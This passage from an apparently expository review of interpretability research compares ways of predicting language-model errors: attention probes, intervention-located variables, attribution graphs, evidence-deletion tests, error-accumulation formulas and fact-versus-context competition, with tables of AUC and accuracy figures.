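| Basketball player's year of birth | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
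| Football team's founding year | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Film's director | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Song's performer | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | – |
| Person's citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | – |
| Organisation's headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |

Attention helps predict errors, but confidence usually predicts them better. Across the three model sizes, confidence scored higher in 14 of the 21 comparisons. Attention scored higher in six, which were all on mother tongues and citizenship. A predictor that used both often did best, so attention sometimes reveals errors that confidence misses. Attention can also show which constraint an answer is likely to break, which confidence can't do because it is a single number for the whole answer.

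In the two smaller models, the probe predicted failure about as well on average from the attention weights in the first half of the layers as from those in all of them. A program could therefore stop halfway through the layers when the probe predicts a wrong answer. In the largest model, using only the first half made the predictions slightly less accurate. These results fit the evidence from Lepori and colleagues that the answer forms around the middle layers.

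### What popularity explains

The last column of the table ranks answers by popularity, without using any information from inside the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure popularity by the number of site links on the Wikidata page of the player, team, film or song. Popularity predicts errors fairly well, and attention weights can predict popularity. The researchers split the 4,022 players with at least 15 links in half, trained a regression on one half to predict popularity from attention weights, and tested it on the other. The rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 in all three models.

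This makes popularity a possible confounder, since reading a name many times may both teach a model the person's year of birth and strengthen its attention to the name. In an invented example, a model attends strongly to 100 famous players and weakly to 100 obscure ones, and gets 80 of the famous and 20 of the obscure ones right. Attention then has an AUC of 0.80, almost the same as the real figure for basketball players. But among the famous players alone, its AUC is 0.5, because the model attends equally to the names it gets right and wrong.

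The real data are less extreme. Attention scored higher than popularity in all twelve comparisons where both were available, although by only 0.01 for football teams in the largest model. Popularity could still be the explanation, because site links are a rough measure of how often a name appeared in the training data, and attention weights may be a better one.

A probe that has learned to detect fame could still flag errors as long as popularity and accuracy go together. It would be of little use when questions differ in some other way, as with the trophy sentence, which has no famous name. SAT Probe was tested on new prompts, but only of the kinds it was trained on. Even a single probe trained on a mixture of the seven single-constraint datasets was tested only on more questions from those seven. Its AUC for football teams in the largest model was 0.71, below the 0.76 for predictions based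 on popularity.

### Variables located by intervention

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested predictors on inputs that differed from those used to train them. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and chose five tasks:

- naming the person who is mentioned only once in a sentence
- saying whether a price lies between two bounds
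- naming the country of a city
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU
- obeying an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter.

They then changed each task in two ways that don't affect the correct way to solve it. For example, they used a new currency symbol, replaced American names with the names of Chinese poets, or added an option containing the false statement that the correct answer is A. All ten changes lowered the model's accuracy.

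Researchers compared three kinds of predictor for whether a model's answer will be correct. The first uses the model's confidence. The second is an ordinary probe, trained on correct and wrong answers to read correctness from activations at a position such as the last token of the prompt. The third uses a variable that the model needs for the task, which the researchers locate by intervention. They propose two predictors of this third kind, counterfactual simulation and value probing.

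The name task, which resembles the one Nasermoghadasi gave GPT-2, shows how both work. If Anna and Tom are at a café and Tom decides to give a book to someone, the answer is "Anna", the first of the two names. Earlier research suggests that models solve such prompts by determining whether the name that isn't repeated came first or second, then copying the name from that position. The variable to locate is therefore the position, "first" or "second".

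To find it, Huang and colleagues take pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and swap part of one activation for the same part of the other:

new activation = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

P keeps only the component along a chosen set of directions, so the rest of the base activation doesn't change. If the variable were the first entry of a two-entry activation, a base of (1, 4) and a source of (−1, 3) would give (−1, 4). Training adjusts the directions until the swap changes the answer the way changing the variable should. For this task, the best results came from 256 directions in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name.

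Counterfactual simulation then scores a new prompt in three steps. Suppose that in the new prompt, Maria and James are at a library and Maria decides to give someone a pen, so the unrepeated name is the second one:

1. Run the new prompt and save the activation at the second "Maria".
2. Copy the located part of it into the run for Anna and Tom. If it holds "second", the answer there should change from "Anna" to "Tom", even though Tom is the repeated name.
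3. Repeat this with other prompts that the model answers correctly, and average the probability of the expected name.

A high average means the new prompt's variable is strong enough to control the answer in other contexts, so the model has probably solved the new prompt in its usual way. A low average suggests that the model has not, and that its answer is less trustworthy.

Value probing uses the same directions without the extra runs. A linear classifier learns to tell "first" from "second" using the located part of the activations from correctly answered prompts. The score for a new prompt is the higher of the classifier's two probabilities, so a prompt with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.55. Unlike the ordinary probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

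The results below give the AUC on familiar inputs, then the AUC after the change, for seven of the ten changes. Each figure is for the best-scoring variant of the method.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
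| Country of a city, translated prompt | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| Country of a city, examples all from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Multiple choice, misleading option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.77 → 0.85 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 |

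Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved AUC over earlier methods by an average of 13.84 per cent. The gain is large for names and prices, where researchers know how the model solves the task, but small for multiple choice, where the 57 subjects share little beyond the question format. Confidence did better than counterfactual simulation on longer Harry Potter passages.

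On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe did as well as counterfactual simulation or better in three of the five tasks, so a researcher who tested only on those inputs would have had no reason to prefer counterfactual simulation, which takes more work. The probe lost much of its advantage after the changes. When the name task was reworded as a short story with a question, the probe's AUC fell to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

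Counterfactual simulation also predicted errors more consistently than confidence did as the task got harder. In the city task, the prompt gives two example cities from one country before asking about a city in another. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72 per cent of the time, and the AUC fell to 0.74 for confidence but stayed at 0.93 for counterfactual simulation.

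The samples are reasonable for comparisons of this size. In most tasks, each test set had 1,024 prompts, half answered correctly and half wrongly. The researchers repeated the tests on three random samples. They chose their settings using only familiar inputs, so the unfamiliar ones did not influence the method. The main weakness is that nearly all the results come from one model.

This evidence is more relevant to wrong dependencies in some tasks than in others. In the name task, the variable records a relation between tokens, because the model has to connect the second "Maria" with the first to identify which name is left over. The price task also requires comparing tokens. The other variables, which are a city's country, the position of the correct option and a tendency to refuse, are not links between words in the same sense.

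Both methods also mainly measure whether a variable is firmly encoded, not whether its value is correct. If the model firmly encodes "first" when the correct value is "second", value probing gives it a high score. Counterfactual simulation can catch this mistake if the researcher works out the expected value from the prompt, but that requires already knowing the answer. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected value to come from the model's own answer, which would make a firm but wrong link look like a sound one. For the trophy sentence, these methods would be better at detecting that the model had no firm link from "it" to either noun than at detecting a firm but wrong link to the suitcase.

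### Errors in the shape of the computation

Attention weights and a single located variable each cover a small part of the computation between prompt and answer. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to predict errors from a map of the whole computation. They predicted whether each step was correct as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked through problems in writing.

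They first replaced each feed-forward block with a transcoder, a network trained to give the same output using only a few active features at a time. For each step, they traced influence backwards from the output to build an attribution graph. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible outputs, and its weighted links show how much one node contributed to another. After removing the least influential parts, they summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how strongly, how densely the nodes were connected, and how certain the output was. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict errors from these numbers.

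The researchers used logical expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. They trained a classifier on each and tested it on all three:

| Trained on | AUC on logic | AUC on arithmetic | AUC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
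| Best score based on the output alone | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

On the kind of problem it was trained on, the classifier outperformed every other method, including an ordinary activation probe, which scored between 0.53 and 0.56. On other kinds of problem, it did worse than the best output-based score in five of six cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns in the graph. Even arithmetic and word problems, which require similar calculations, differed too much for a classifier trained on one to work on the other.

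The test sets also contain few errors. Only 0.2 per cent of the 126,624 steps in the logic data are wrong, so the fifth set aside for testing contains about 50 errors. The arithmetic test set has about 370. The random split may have put steps from the same expression into both training and test data, which would make the test easier.

Even a classifier with a high AUC has limited practical use when errors are rare. If the classifier were set to catch 95 per cent of the errors in arithmetic, it would also flag 37 per cent of the correct steps. Since only 1.2 per cent of steps are wrong, about 97 of every 100 flagged steps would be correct.

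Although the graph is made of links, the classifier's inputs don't identify which token each link comes from, so these results don't show that wrong links between tokens predict errors. Zhao and colleagues also removed one group of measurements at a time on the arithmetic problems. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.91 without the measures of how the graph is connected, and to 0.88 without the measures of how active and influential the features were. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the strength of individual features.

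In one arithmetic problem, the researchers traced a flagged step to a feature associated with multiplication that was active too early. When they switched the feature off, the model gave the correct answer. The graph can therefore help locate a real fault, but one case is not enough to tell how often it does.

### A correlation between models

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) look directly for the kind of mistake Dong and colleagues describe, in which a word takes on a meaning that its context rules out. For example, a model reads that someone in a forest sees a trunk and wrongly says the trunk is a car part. Bhatia and colleagues attribute such errors to a conflict between a fast route, which follows common associations such as trunk and car, and a slower one, which uses the context.

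The average coherence of a model's contextual processing has a reported correlation of −0.863 with how often the model hallucinates, or states things that are false or unsupported. This correlation is strong, but it is a comparison between models. A model with a high average may hallucinate less, but the average doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. To predict that, the score would have to differ between right and wrong answers from the same model.

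A correlation across models is also reliable only if it includes many models. The tests of the method's explanations used six models, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters. With six models, a correlation of −0.863 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.98 to −0.17. Differences in the models' general ability could also explain the correlation. Bhatia and colleagues expect models with poorer representations to hallucinate more and to give their method a weaker signal.

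A revised version of the method works on individual prompts. At each layer, it finds the words that the activation at the answer position most favours, and links them by token replacement. To measure the link from "forest" to "tree", for example, it replaces the prompt token that most supports "forest" with an unrelated one and records how much the probability of "tree" falls:

link from v to w = P(w | original prompt) − P(w | prompt with the main evidence for v replaced)

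The researchers use these maps to score how well each layer's activation fits the context, and they report that the score strongly predicts failures on Lepori and colleagues' word-meaning questions. This score is closer to a useful predictor, since it can fall at a particular layer of a particular run. But the researchers used the benchmark's correct and incorrect answers to choose how many words to include in each map, so that both would appear. Someone checking a new answer would not have that information.

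### Newer models and unfamiliar code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It adapts both of Huang and colleagues' methods to programming. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then judged, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each program was correct. The task was to predict when this verdict was right. The verdict was also the variable to locate, so for counterfactual simulation the researchers copied it from one judgement into 16 others and checked whether those judgements changed to match.

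They tested the predictors on unfamiliar inputs in two ways. First, they trained the predictors on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another. The set of problems was the same for Python, C++ and Java, but no problem appeared in both training and testing. Second, they trained the predictors on one benchmark and tested them on another, using LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use existing software libraries.

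For Qwen3-Coder, value probing kept most of its advantage over confidence when the language changed. Its AUC was 0.09 higher than that of confidence, compared with 0.11 higher on familiar inputs. It was also 0.04 higher on average than that of the best method that did not use a located variable. For gpt-oss, no method was clearly better than the others. When the benchmark changed, no method reliably predicted whether either model's verdict was correct.

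Value probing was often the weaker of the two methods in Huang and colleagues' tests, but it did best here. Campos and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the directions found by intervention, not from running further interventions on each new answer. If that is generally true, the method needs much less computation, because the compute-intensive search happens only once.

Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the programs themselves were correct. These predictors transferred better between benchmarks, largely because they detected problems that the model tends to fail. They were much worse at picking the correct program from several attempts at the same problem. Difficulty affects these predictions in the same way that fame does for basketball players. A predictor can score well by separating easy questions from hard ones while revealing little about what went wrong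 in a particular answer.

On current evidence, variables located by intervention are the best predictors of errors on unfamiliar inputs, as long as the model still solves the task in the same way. It usually does when names, currency or programming language change, but may not when the task changes from puzzles to practical programming. Ordinary probes and attribution graphs can do very well on familiar inputs and then fall to chance or below on unfamiliar ones, so their scores on familiar inputs are a poor guide to how well they will generalize. The model's confidence is also an inconsistent predictor, but any measure of dependency should have to beat it, because confidence takes no extra work to obtain and sometimes predicts errors better.

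## Could wrong dependencies accompany errors without causing them?

Wrong dependencies could accompany wrong answers without contributing to them. A player's fame may be related in the same way to errors about the player's year of birth. The pattern Dong and colleagues report could arise because something else causes both the wrong dependencies and the wrong answers, or even if the two were unrelated.

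### Counting the right answers as well

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 50 wrong. A researcher finds a wrong dependency in 35 of the wrong answers and in 60 of the right ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dependency | 35 | 60 | 37 |
| No wrong dependency | 15 | 90 | 14 |

A wrong dependency appears in 70 per cent of the errors, but only 37 per cent of the answers with a wrong dependency are wrong. Right answers are less likely than wrong ones to have a wrong dependency, but they are three times as common, so they make up most of the answers that have one.

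The association in the table is still real, since answers with wrong dependencies have an error rate of 37 per cent, well above the 14 per cent for the other answers. If the association were entirely causal and the two groups were otherwise alike, correcting all 95 wrong dependencies would lower the first group's error rate to 14 per cent, leaving about 14 of its 35 errors. The correction would therefore fix about 21 of the model's 50 errors, or about 43 per cent rather than 70.

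The same table can also arise when wrong dependencies have no effect at all. Suppose half of the questions are hard and half are easy:

| Questions | Wrong dependency? | Answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 70 | 35 | 50 |
| Hard | No | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| Easy | Yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | No | 75 | 0 | 0 |

The totals match the first table. But the model gets half of the hard questions wrong whether or not it encodes a wrong dependency, and it gets none of the easy ones wrong. Difficulty causes both the wrong dependencies and the wrong answers, so correcting the dependencies would not reduce the errors.

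Rare or damaged words could lead to both wrong dependencies and wrong answers, without the first causing the second. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a typing error such as "porblem" can make a model split a familiar word into unusual fragments. The model may then attend to those fragments in odd ways, and it may separately fail to understand the question. Long and deeply nested sentences could have a similar effect.

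A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing questions that are equally hard. Pairs like the two versions of the trophy sentence are useful because they differ by only one word. But matching accounts only for the kinds of difficulty the researcher has thought of.

### Searching until a token looks wrong

The more tokens a sentence has, the more likely it is that at least one looks abnormal by chance. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and each looks abnormal 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others and of the answer. The chance that none looks abnormal is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so about 64 per cent of such sentences contain at least one abnormal-looking token.

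So a researcher who searches the wrongly answered sentences for an odd token will find one in about 64 per cent of them. The same search would succeed equally often among the correctly answered sentences, but the researcher has less reason to run it there.

Looking at links instead of tokens makes this worse. In a decoder, 20 tokens have 190 possible links from a token to an earlier one. If each link looks abnormal 5 per cent of the time, a sentence of this length has 9.5 abnormal links on average, and almost every such sentence has at least one. Trying several layers, distance measures or replacement words further increases the chance of finding an abnormal link.

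Real tokens are not independent. One strange word can disturb the activations at many later positions, so abnormal tokens probably cluster in certain sentences. Clustering lowers the 64 per cent figure, to as little as 5 per cent if all 20 tokens always become abnormal together.

The researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the token in advance, such as "it" in the trophy sentence, which keeps the rate of false alarms at 5 per cent. Or they can search every token with a stricter threshold. If each token looks abnormal only 0.25 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent of sentences contain an abnormal-looking token by chance. Either way, they should judge the dependencies before learning which answers were wrong.

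### Mistakes in the reference

Judging a dependency wrong requires a reference for the correct one, and that reference may contain mistakes. Suppose the trophy sentence ends in "small", but an annotator marks "it" as referring to the trophy. If the answer key comes from the same annotation, a model that links "it" to the suitcase and answers "the suitcase" is scored as having both a wrong dependency and a wrong answer, although it got both right.

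A few such annotation mistakes can matter a lot when the model is good. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have this fault, and the model answers them all correctly but gets 30 others wrong. The researcher would count 50 errors, and the 20 false ones would all appear to support the theory. Having different people annotate the links and the answers would make such matching mistakes less likely.

Automatic parsers and probes make mistakes of their own. As with probes that favour neighbouring words, these mistakes may be most common in the sentences that the model also gets wrong, which could create a false association between wrong dependencies and errors. Differences in annotation convention can instead hide a real association, because they add wrong dependencies to right and wrong answers alike.

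### Where activations move and where the damage arises

The input may also cause an abnormal activation that does little harm. Labiosa and colleagues used noisy text to test whether the layers where noise changes activations most are also those where copying in clean activations repairs the most failures.

In Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, the two main models that passed the reliability check, restoring activations tended to help least in the layers where they had moved furthest. The rank correlations between the size of the shift and the success of the repair ranged from −0.72 to −0.88.

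For example, a typing error changes Llama 3's activations slightly in the early layers and more in the later ones, but repairs work best at layer 1 and help only through layer 8. A researcher who looked for the largest change would therefore find the late layers, where the error's effects have accumulated, and miss the early layers, where the damage is easiest to undo.

The result for Phi-3.5 is harder to interpret. Its activations move a long way in the earliest layers, but by the last layer that distance has shrunk by 34 to 60 per cent. Repairs also work best in early layers, so this decline alone would suggest a positive correlation. An early spike in distance followed by a slow rise could explain the observed negative correlation. Neighbouring layers are also so similar that the researchers estimate each correlation rests on only three to five independent measurements.

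Part of the shift disappears. If later layers absorb a disturbance, a wrong dependency that a researcher measures in an early layer may never affect the output.

Comparing the two models shows more directly that a large shift in activations need not mean a large loss of accuracy. With three further kinds of typing error, the average distance at the final layer was 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5 and 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama 3. Llama 3's activations moved at least four times as far, but it still correctly answered 87 to 90 per cent of the questions it had got right without the errors, compared with only 60 to 72 per cent for Phi-3.5. Distances in the two models are not strictly comparable, because their activations may be spread out differently.

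Labiosa and colleagues also trained small add-on modules, called adapters, to compensate for the noise in school mathematics problems. In Llama 3, an adapter in layers 5 to 9 lowered accuracy on noisy problems by 6.4 percentage points, while one in layers 27 to 31 raised it by 1.1. They attribute the harm to the fact that an early adapter affects every later layer, even when the text is clean. The layer identified as responsible therefore differed under each of three criteria: the largest shift, the most successful restoration and the best place for a learned correction.

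### Right answers without the evidence

If wrong dependencies cause errors, right answers should usually depend on the right words. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues, 2024) tested this by deleting the part of a text that justified the answer. In one story, a kitten called Cotton "wasn't alone in her little home". XLNet, a transformer from 2019, correctly answered "no" when asked whether Cotton lived alone, and it still answered "no" after the researchers deleted the sentence containing those words.

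They used stories from CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts in which annotators have marked the evidence for each answer. They cut off each story after the evidence, so that no later sentence could repeat it, and then deleted the sentences that contained it. Most questions required the model to pick a phrase from the story. For these, if the deletion had removed the answer, the researchers put it back at the end, either on its own or within an unrelated sentence.

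The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the original correct answer:

| Model | Evidence present | Evidence deleted, answer as a fragment | Evidence deleted, answer in an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 46.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 |
| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 42.4 |

The models gave the original answer in about half of cases after the evidence for it was removed. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a larger model that needed no training on the task, still did so in 28.0 per cent of cases with the fragment and 17.3 per cent with the sentence.

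The fragment makes the test easier than it seems. One text said that an organisation "was founded in 1967", and the altered version ended with just "1967." BERT-large answered "1967" when asked when the organisation began, and a person who had to pick a phrase might well do the same. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, RoBERTa-large's score rose from 64.5 to 70.0 per cent when a fragment replaced the evidence, but fell to 18.4 per cent when the answer appeared in an unrelated sentence.

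The models also had little opportunity to learn when to say "unknown". Only 1.26 per cent of the CoQA training questions had that answer, and none of the HotpotQA questions did.

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the evidence was not necessary for the answers. This doesn't prove that the models didn't use it when it was there. A model may use the evidence in the full story and rely on a nearby date or colour when the evidence is missing.

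Their retraining experiment is more informative. They trained the same models to give the usual answer when the evidence was present and "unknown" when it was absent. RoBERTa-large then matched the original answer in only 5.0 per cent of cases when the evidence was deleted, while its score on stories with the evidence fell only from 77.3 to 76.7 per cent.

Before retraining, deleting the evidence left the activations of the remaining words with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to their original values. After retraining, the similarity was 0.74. The activations had therefore come to depend much more on the evidence, but the model answered ordinary questions about as well as before. Its earlier weak dependence on the evidence had evidently not been causing many of its errors.

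BERT partly learned a shortcut from the retraining. BERT-large output "unknown" in 94 per cent of cases when the answer appeared in a fragment, but in only 52 per cent when it appeared in an unrelated sentence. RoBERTa-large output "unknown" in at least 93 per cent of cases in both conditions.

### When the evidence says the opposite

Chaturvedi and colleagues also rewrote the evidence to reverse the correct answer to a yes/no question. For example, one question about a news story was whether someone had broken into a house. In the original story, someone had apparently kicked in the door. They changed this to an open door, which suggested that the killers "had been invited in".

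They did this for 275 questions from CoQA and 159 from HotpotQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and dataset | Original text | Rewritten text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, CoQA | 84.7 | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, CoQA | 94.2 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| XLNet-large, CoQA | 90.2 | 68.7 | 59.6 |
| BERT-large, HotpotQA | 71.1 | 39.0 | 10.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, HotpotQA | 84.9 | 62.3 | 49.1 |
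| XLNet-large, HotpotQA | 84.3 | 47.8 | 33.3 |

BERT-large answered 71.1 per cent of the original HotpotQA questions correctly, but it got both versions right in only about one case in ten. For most of the questions, it must have given the same answer to both texts.

A model that responds too weakly to the evidence can therefore be right about the original text and wrong about the rewritten one, even though its fault is the same in both cases. If the researchers had tested only the rewritten texts, they would have found the fault together with errors and missed that it also occurs with correct answers. How often a missing dependency accompanies an error depends partly on how often other cues happen to favour the correct answer.

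RoBERTa-large failed to change a correct answer in 73 of the CoQA cases. Only six of these involved simply adding or removing a negation, so the models' problem was not limited to the word "not". Retraining on deleted evidence made no significant difference to the results.

A third experiment used short sentences such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house." BERT-large answered 95.2 per cent of questions like "Was the car red?" correctly, but only 77.3 per cent of questions like "Was there a red car?" When the researchers replaced "there" with "the", producing the ungrammatical "Was the a red car?", its score rose to 98.1 per cent. The sentences stayed the same, so the errors depended on an unimportant word in the question. Because BERT processes the question and the sentence together, that word may have altered the link between "car" and "blue", but it may also have affected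 the answer directly.

The models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, so the error rates say little about current systems.

### Links the task does not require

Some models solve a task well without the links a person would expect. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of matching brackets, such as "[()]". A person would work out which bracket may close next by finding the last open bracket without a partner, but a model can solve the task without focusing its attention there.

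Two-layer models with at least 97 per cent accuracy had widely different attention patterns, which typically did not follow the bracket structure. Wen and colleagues prove that attention spread evenly over all earlier brackets can be enough for the task.

This works because matching pairs can cancel out. Suppose an opening bracket adds a vector to the total and its closing partner subtracts the same vector. If the model weights all brackets equally, only the vectors of brackets that are still open remain in the total, and the feed-forward block can determine which bracket must close next. The attention weights at the matched brackets look like wrong links individually, but their joint effect is zero.

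The result concerns attention weights in an artificial language, not token replacement in English. Still, it is a clear case where comparing individual links with a reference would find faults in a model that answers almost perfectly.

Words without an obvious connection to an answer can also make it more likely. In one example from *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a sentence about a student listening to Einstein's lecture includes "learned the theory of", followed by "relativity". The researchers replaced the phrase with "studied the principle of", which they consider equivalent in meaning, and measured the change in the log-odds of "relativity".

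In 82.4 per cent of cases, such replacements lowered Llama 2 7B's log-odds for the answer by more than 1. The researchers then removed the main evidence, for example by changing Einstein's name to Lily. Even then, the answer's log-odds were on average 2.24 higher with the original phrase than with the replacement. An increase of this size would raise a probability of 0.7 per cent for "relativity" to about 6 per cent.

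The effect was less consistent in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Without the evidence, the original phrase raised the log-odds in 58.8 per cent of cases and slightly lowered them in the rest.

Huang, Zhang and Zhang suggest that a model may use such phrases deliberately to help produce the answer. A simpler explanation is that "the theory of relativity" is a more common expression than "the principle of relativity". Oh and Schuler found that words which often occur together matter most for prediction, which would lead us to expect this result. Huang, Zhang and Zhang also kept only cases where the model's own wording had led to the answer, so other wordings would tend to do worse. All the percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that the sample was very small.

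The effect is relevant to errors even if its cause is ordinary. If a test counted a strong link from "theory" to "relativity" as wrong because Einstein is the real evidence, it would detect a wrong dependency even when the model answered correctly.

### Small errors that add up

Other accounts explain errors without appealing to wrongly linked words. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) consider long, repetitive tasks, such as adding large numbers or reversing a list, in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. At each step, the model needs only a few tokens, but it also attends slightly to irrelevant ones. They argue that these small errors in attention accumulate until they change the output.

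Their argument compares the real model with an ideal one that always gives the right answer:

1. The real model behaves like the ideal one with slightly wrong parameters, so its output vector differs from the ideal vector by some error.
2. The model makes a mistake if the length of this error exceeds a threshold τ at any step.
3. The largest error has q independent components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²c², where c is the length of the task.
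4. The accuracy is the probability that the length of this largest error stays below τ.

This gives a formula with two adjustable parameters, q and r:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), with r = qσ²/τ²

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function, which is the integral that defines Γ taken only up to a finite limit. The parameter r measures the noise relative to the threshold, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one.

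The formula is much simpler when q is 2:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent for a task of length 50, 63 per cent for length 100 and 22 per cent for length 200. If the model instead had a fixed chance of error at each step and the same 63 per cent accuracy at length 100, its accuracy would be 80 per cent at length 50 and 40 per cent at length 200. With an accumulating error, accuracy is thus nearly perfect on short tasks and falls steeply as tasks get longer.

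Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well. For list reversal with Flash, for example, the best fit was r = 0.000267 and q = 4.2. The formula did not fit the results for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro at all. It did fit when the prompt prescribed a method of adding, so the researchers suspect that Pro had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

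The good fit supports a threshold more than it supports the role of attention. The researchers measured only accuracy, and any other noise that grew with the length of the task could produce the same curve. The fit also doesn't show whether the variance grows in proportion to c² or to c. Both fitted equally well on average, although the values of q were harder to interpret with c.

They also found a prompt that reduced errors in multiplication by having Flash label each digit with its place in the number, which should make the right digit easier to attend to. With this prompt, Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary one. This fits their account, but the new prompt also prescribed a different way of multiplying, so the improvement may not be due to the labels alone.

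This account allows for faulty dependencies, since attention to an irrelevant token is a dependency that the task does not call for. It describes how weak dependencies of this kind could arise in large numbers and combine, but it conflicts with the idea that an error stems from a few specific tokens. Suppose 100 irrelevant tokens each add 0.011 to an error, and the answer is wrong if the total exceeds 1. The total is 1.1, and removing any one of the faulty links still leaves 1.089. The researcher would have to remove ten links to correct the answer, and could choose any ten.

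### A stored fact against the text

A model can also attend to the right word and still give the wrong answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The right answer here is "Google", but the model has learned "Apple" from its training data. The 10,000 prompts were about facts that the model could complete correctly when the prompt didn't contradict them.

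The smallest GPT-2 gave the word from the text a higher score in 96 per cent of cases. The researchers measured how much each attention head raised or lowered the scores of both words at the last position. Several heads strongly favoured "Google", and two heads in the last two layers favoured "Apple".

Both groups of heads attended mainly to the same token, "Google". The first group copied it, while the two opposing heads lowered its score and did little to raise that of "Apple". When the researchers disabled those two heads, the model gave the stored fact in 0.65 per cent of cases, down from 4.13 per cent.

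They then multiplied by five the attention that these two heads paid to "Google" from the last position. The share of answers with the stored fact rose from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same change to three attention weights raised it from 30 to 50 per cent. More attention to the word that the text called for thus made the model less likely to say it. (The larger weights no longer sum to 1 with the others, so the models may never produce such a pattern on their own.)

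Yuksekgonul and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which more attention to the relevant words usually came with correct answers. The pattern depends on what a head does with the information it receives. Replacing "Google" with "Microsoft" would probably shift the activation at the last position whether the model was about to answer "Google" or "Apple", so we couldn't tell from the size of the shift which answer was coming.

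The competition therefore explains some errors without any wrong link between words, though a link may still be missing. In the early layers, information about "Apple" is strongest at "iPhone", and one could say that the second "iPhone" should have depended more on the redefinition. But strengthening that link would be only one way to change the answer, because the heads that read from "Google" also affect it.

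Models also gave the stored fact more often when the two candidate answers were similar in meaning, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones. Similarity could therefore be another common cause of wrong dependencies and errors, because it also affects the results of tests that replace one word with another.

### Missing knowledge

The simplest rival explanation is that the model never learned the fact. Asked for the birth year of an obscure basketball player, it may link "born" to the right name and interpret the question correctly, but have no year to retrieve. Its answer will then be a guess, and changing the links between the words in the prompt cannot supply the year.

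Missing knowledge could also cause the weak attention to obscure players' names, in which case strengthening that attention would not help. Researchers can check this by adding the relevant fact to the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it was able to process the question but probably lacked the knowledge or could not retrieve it.

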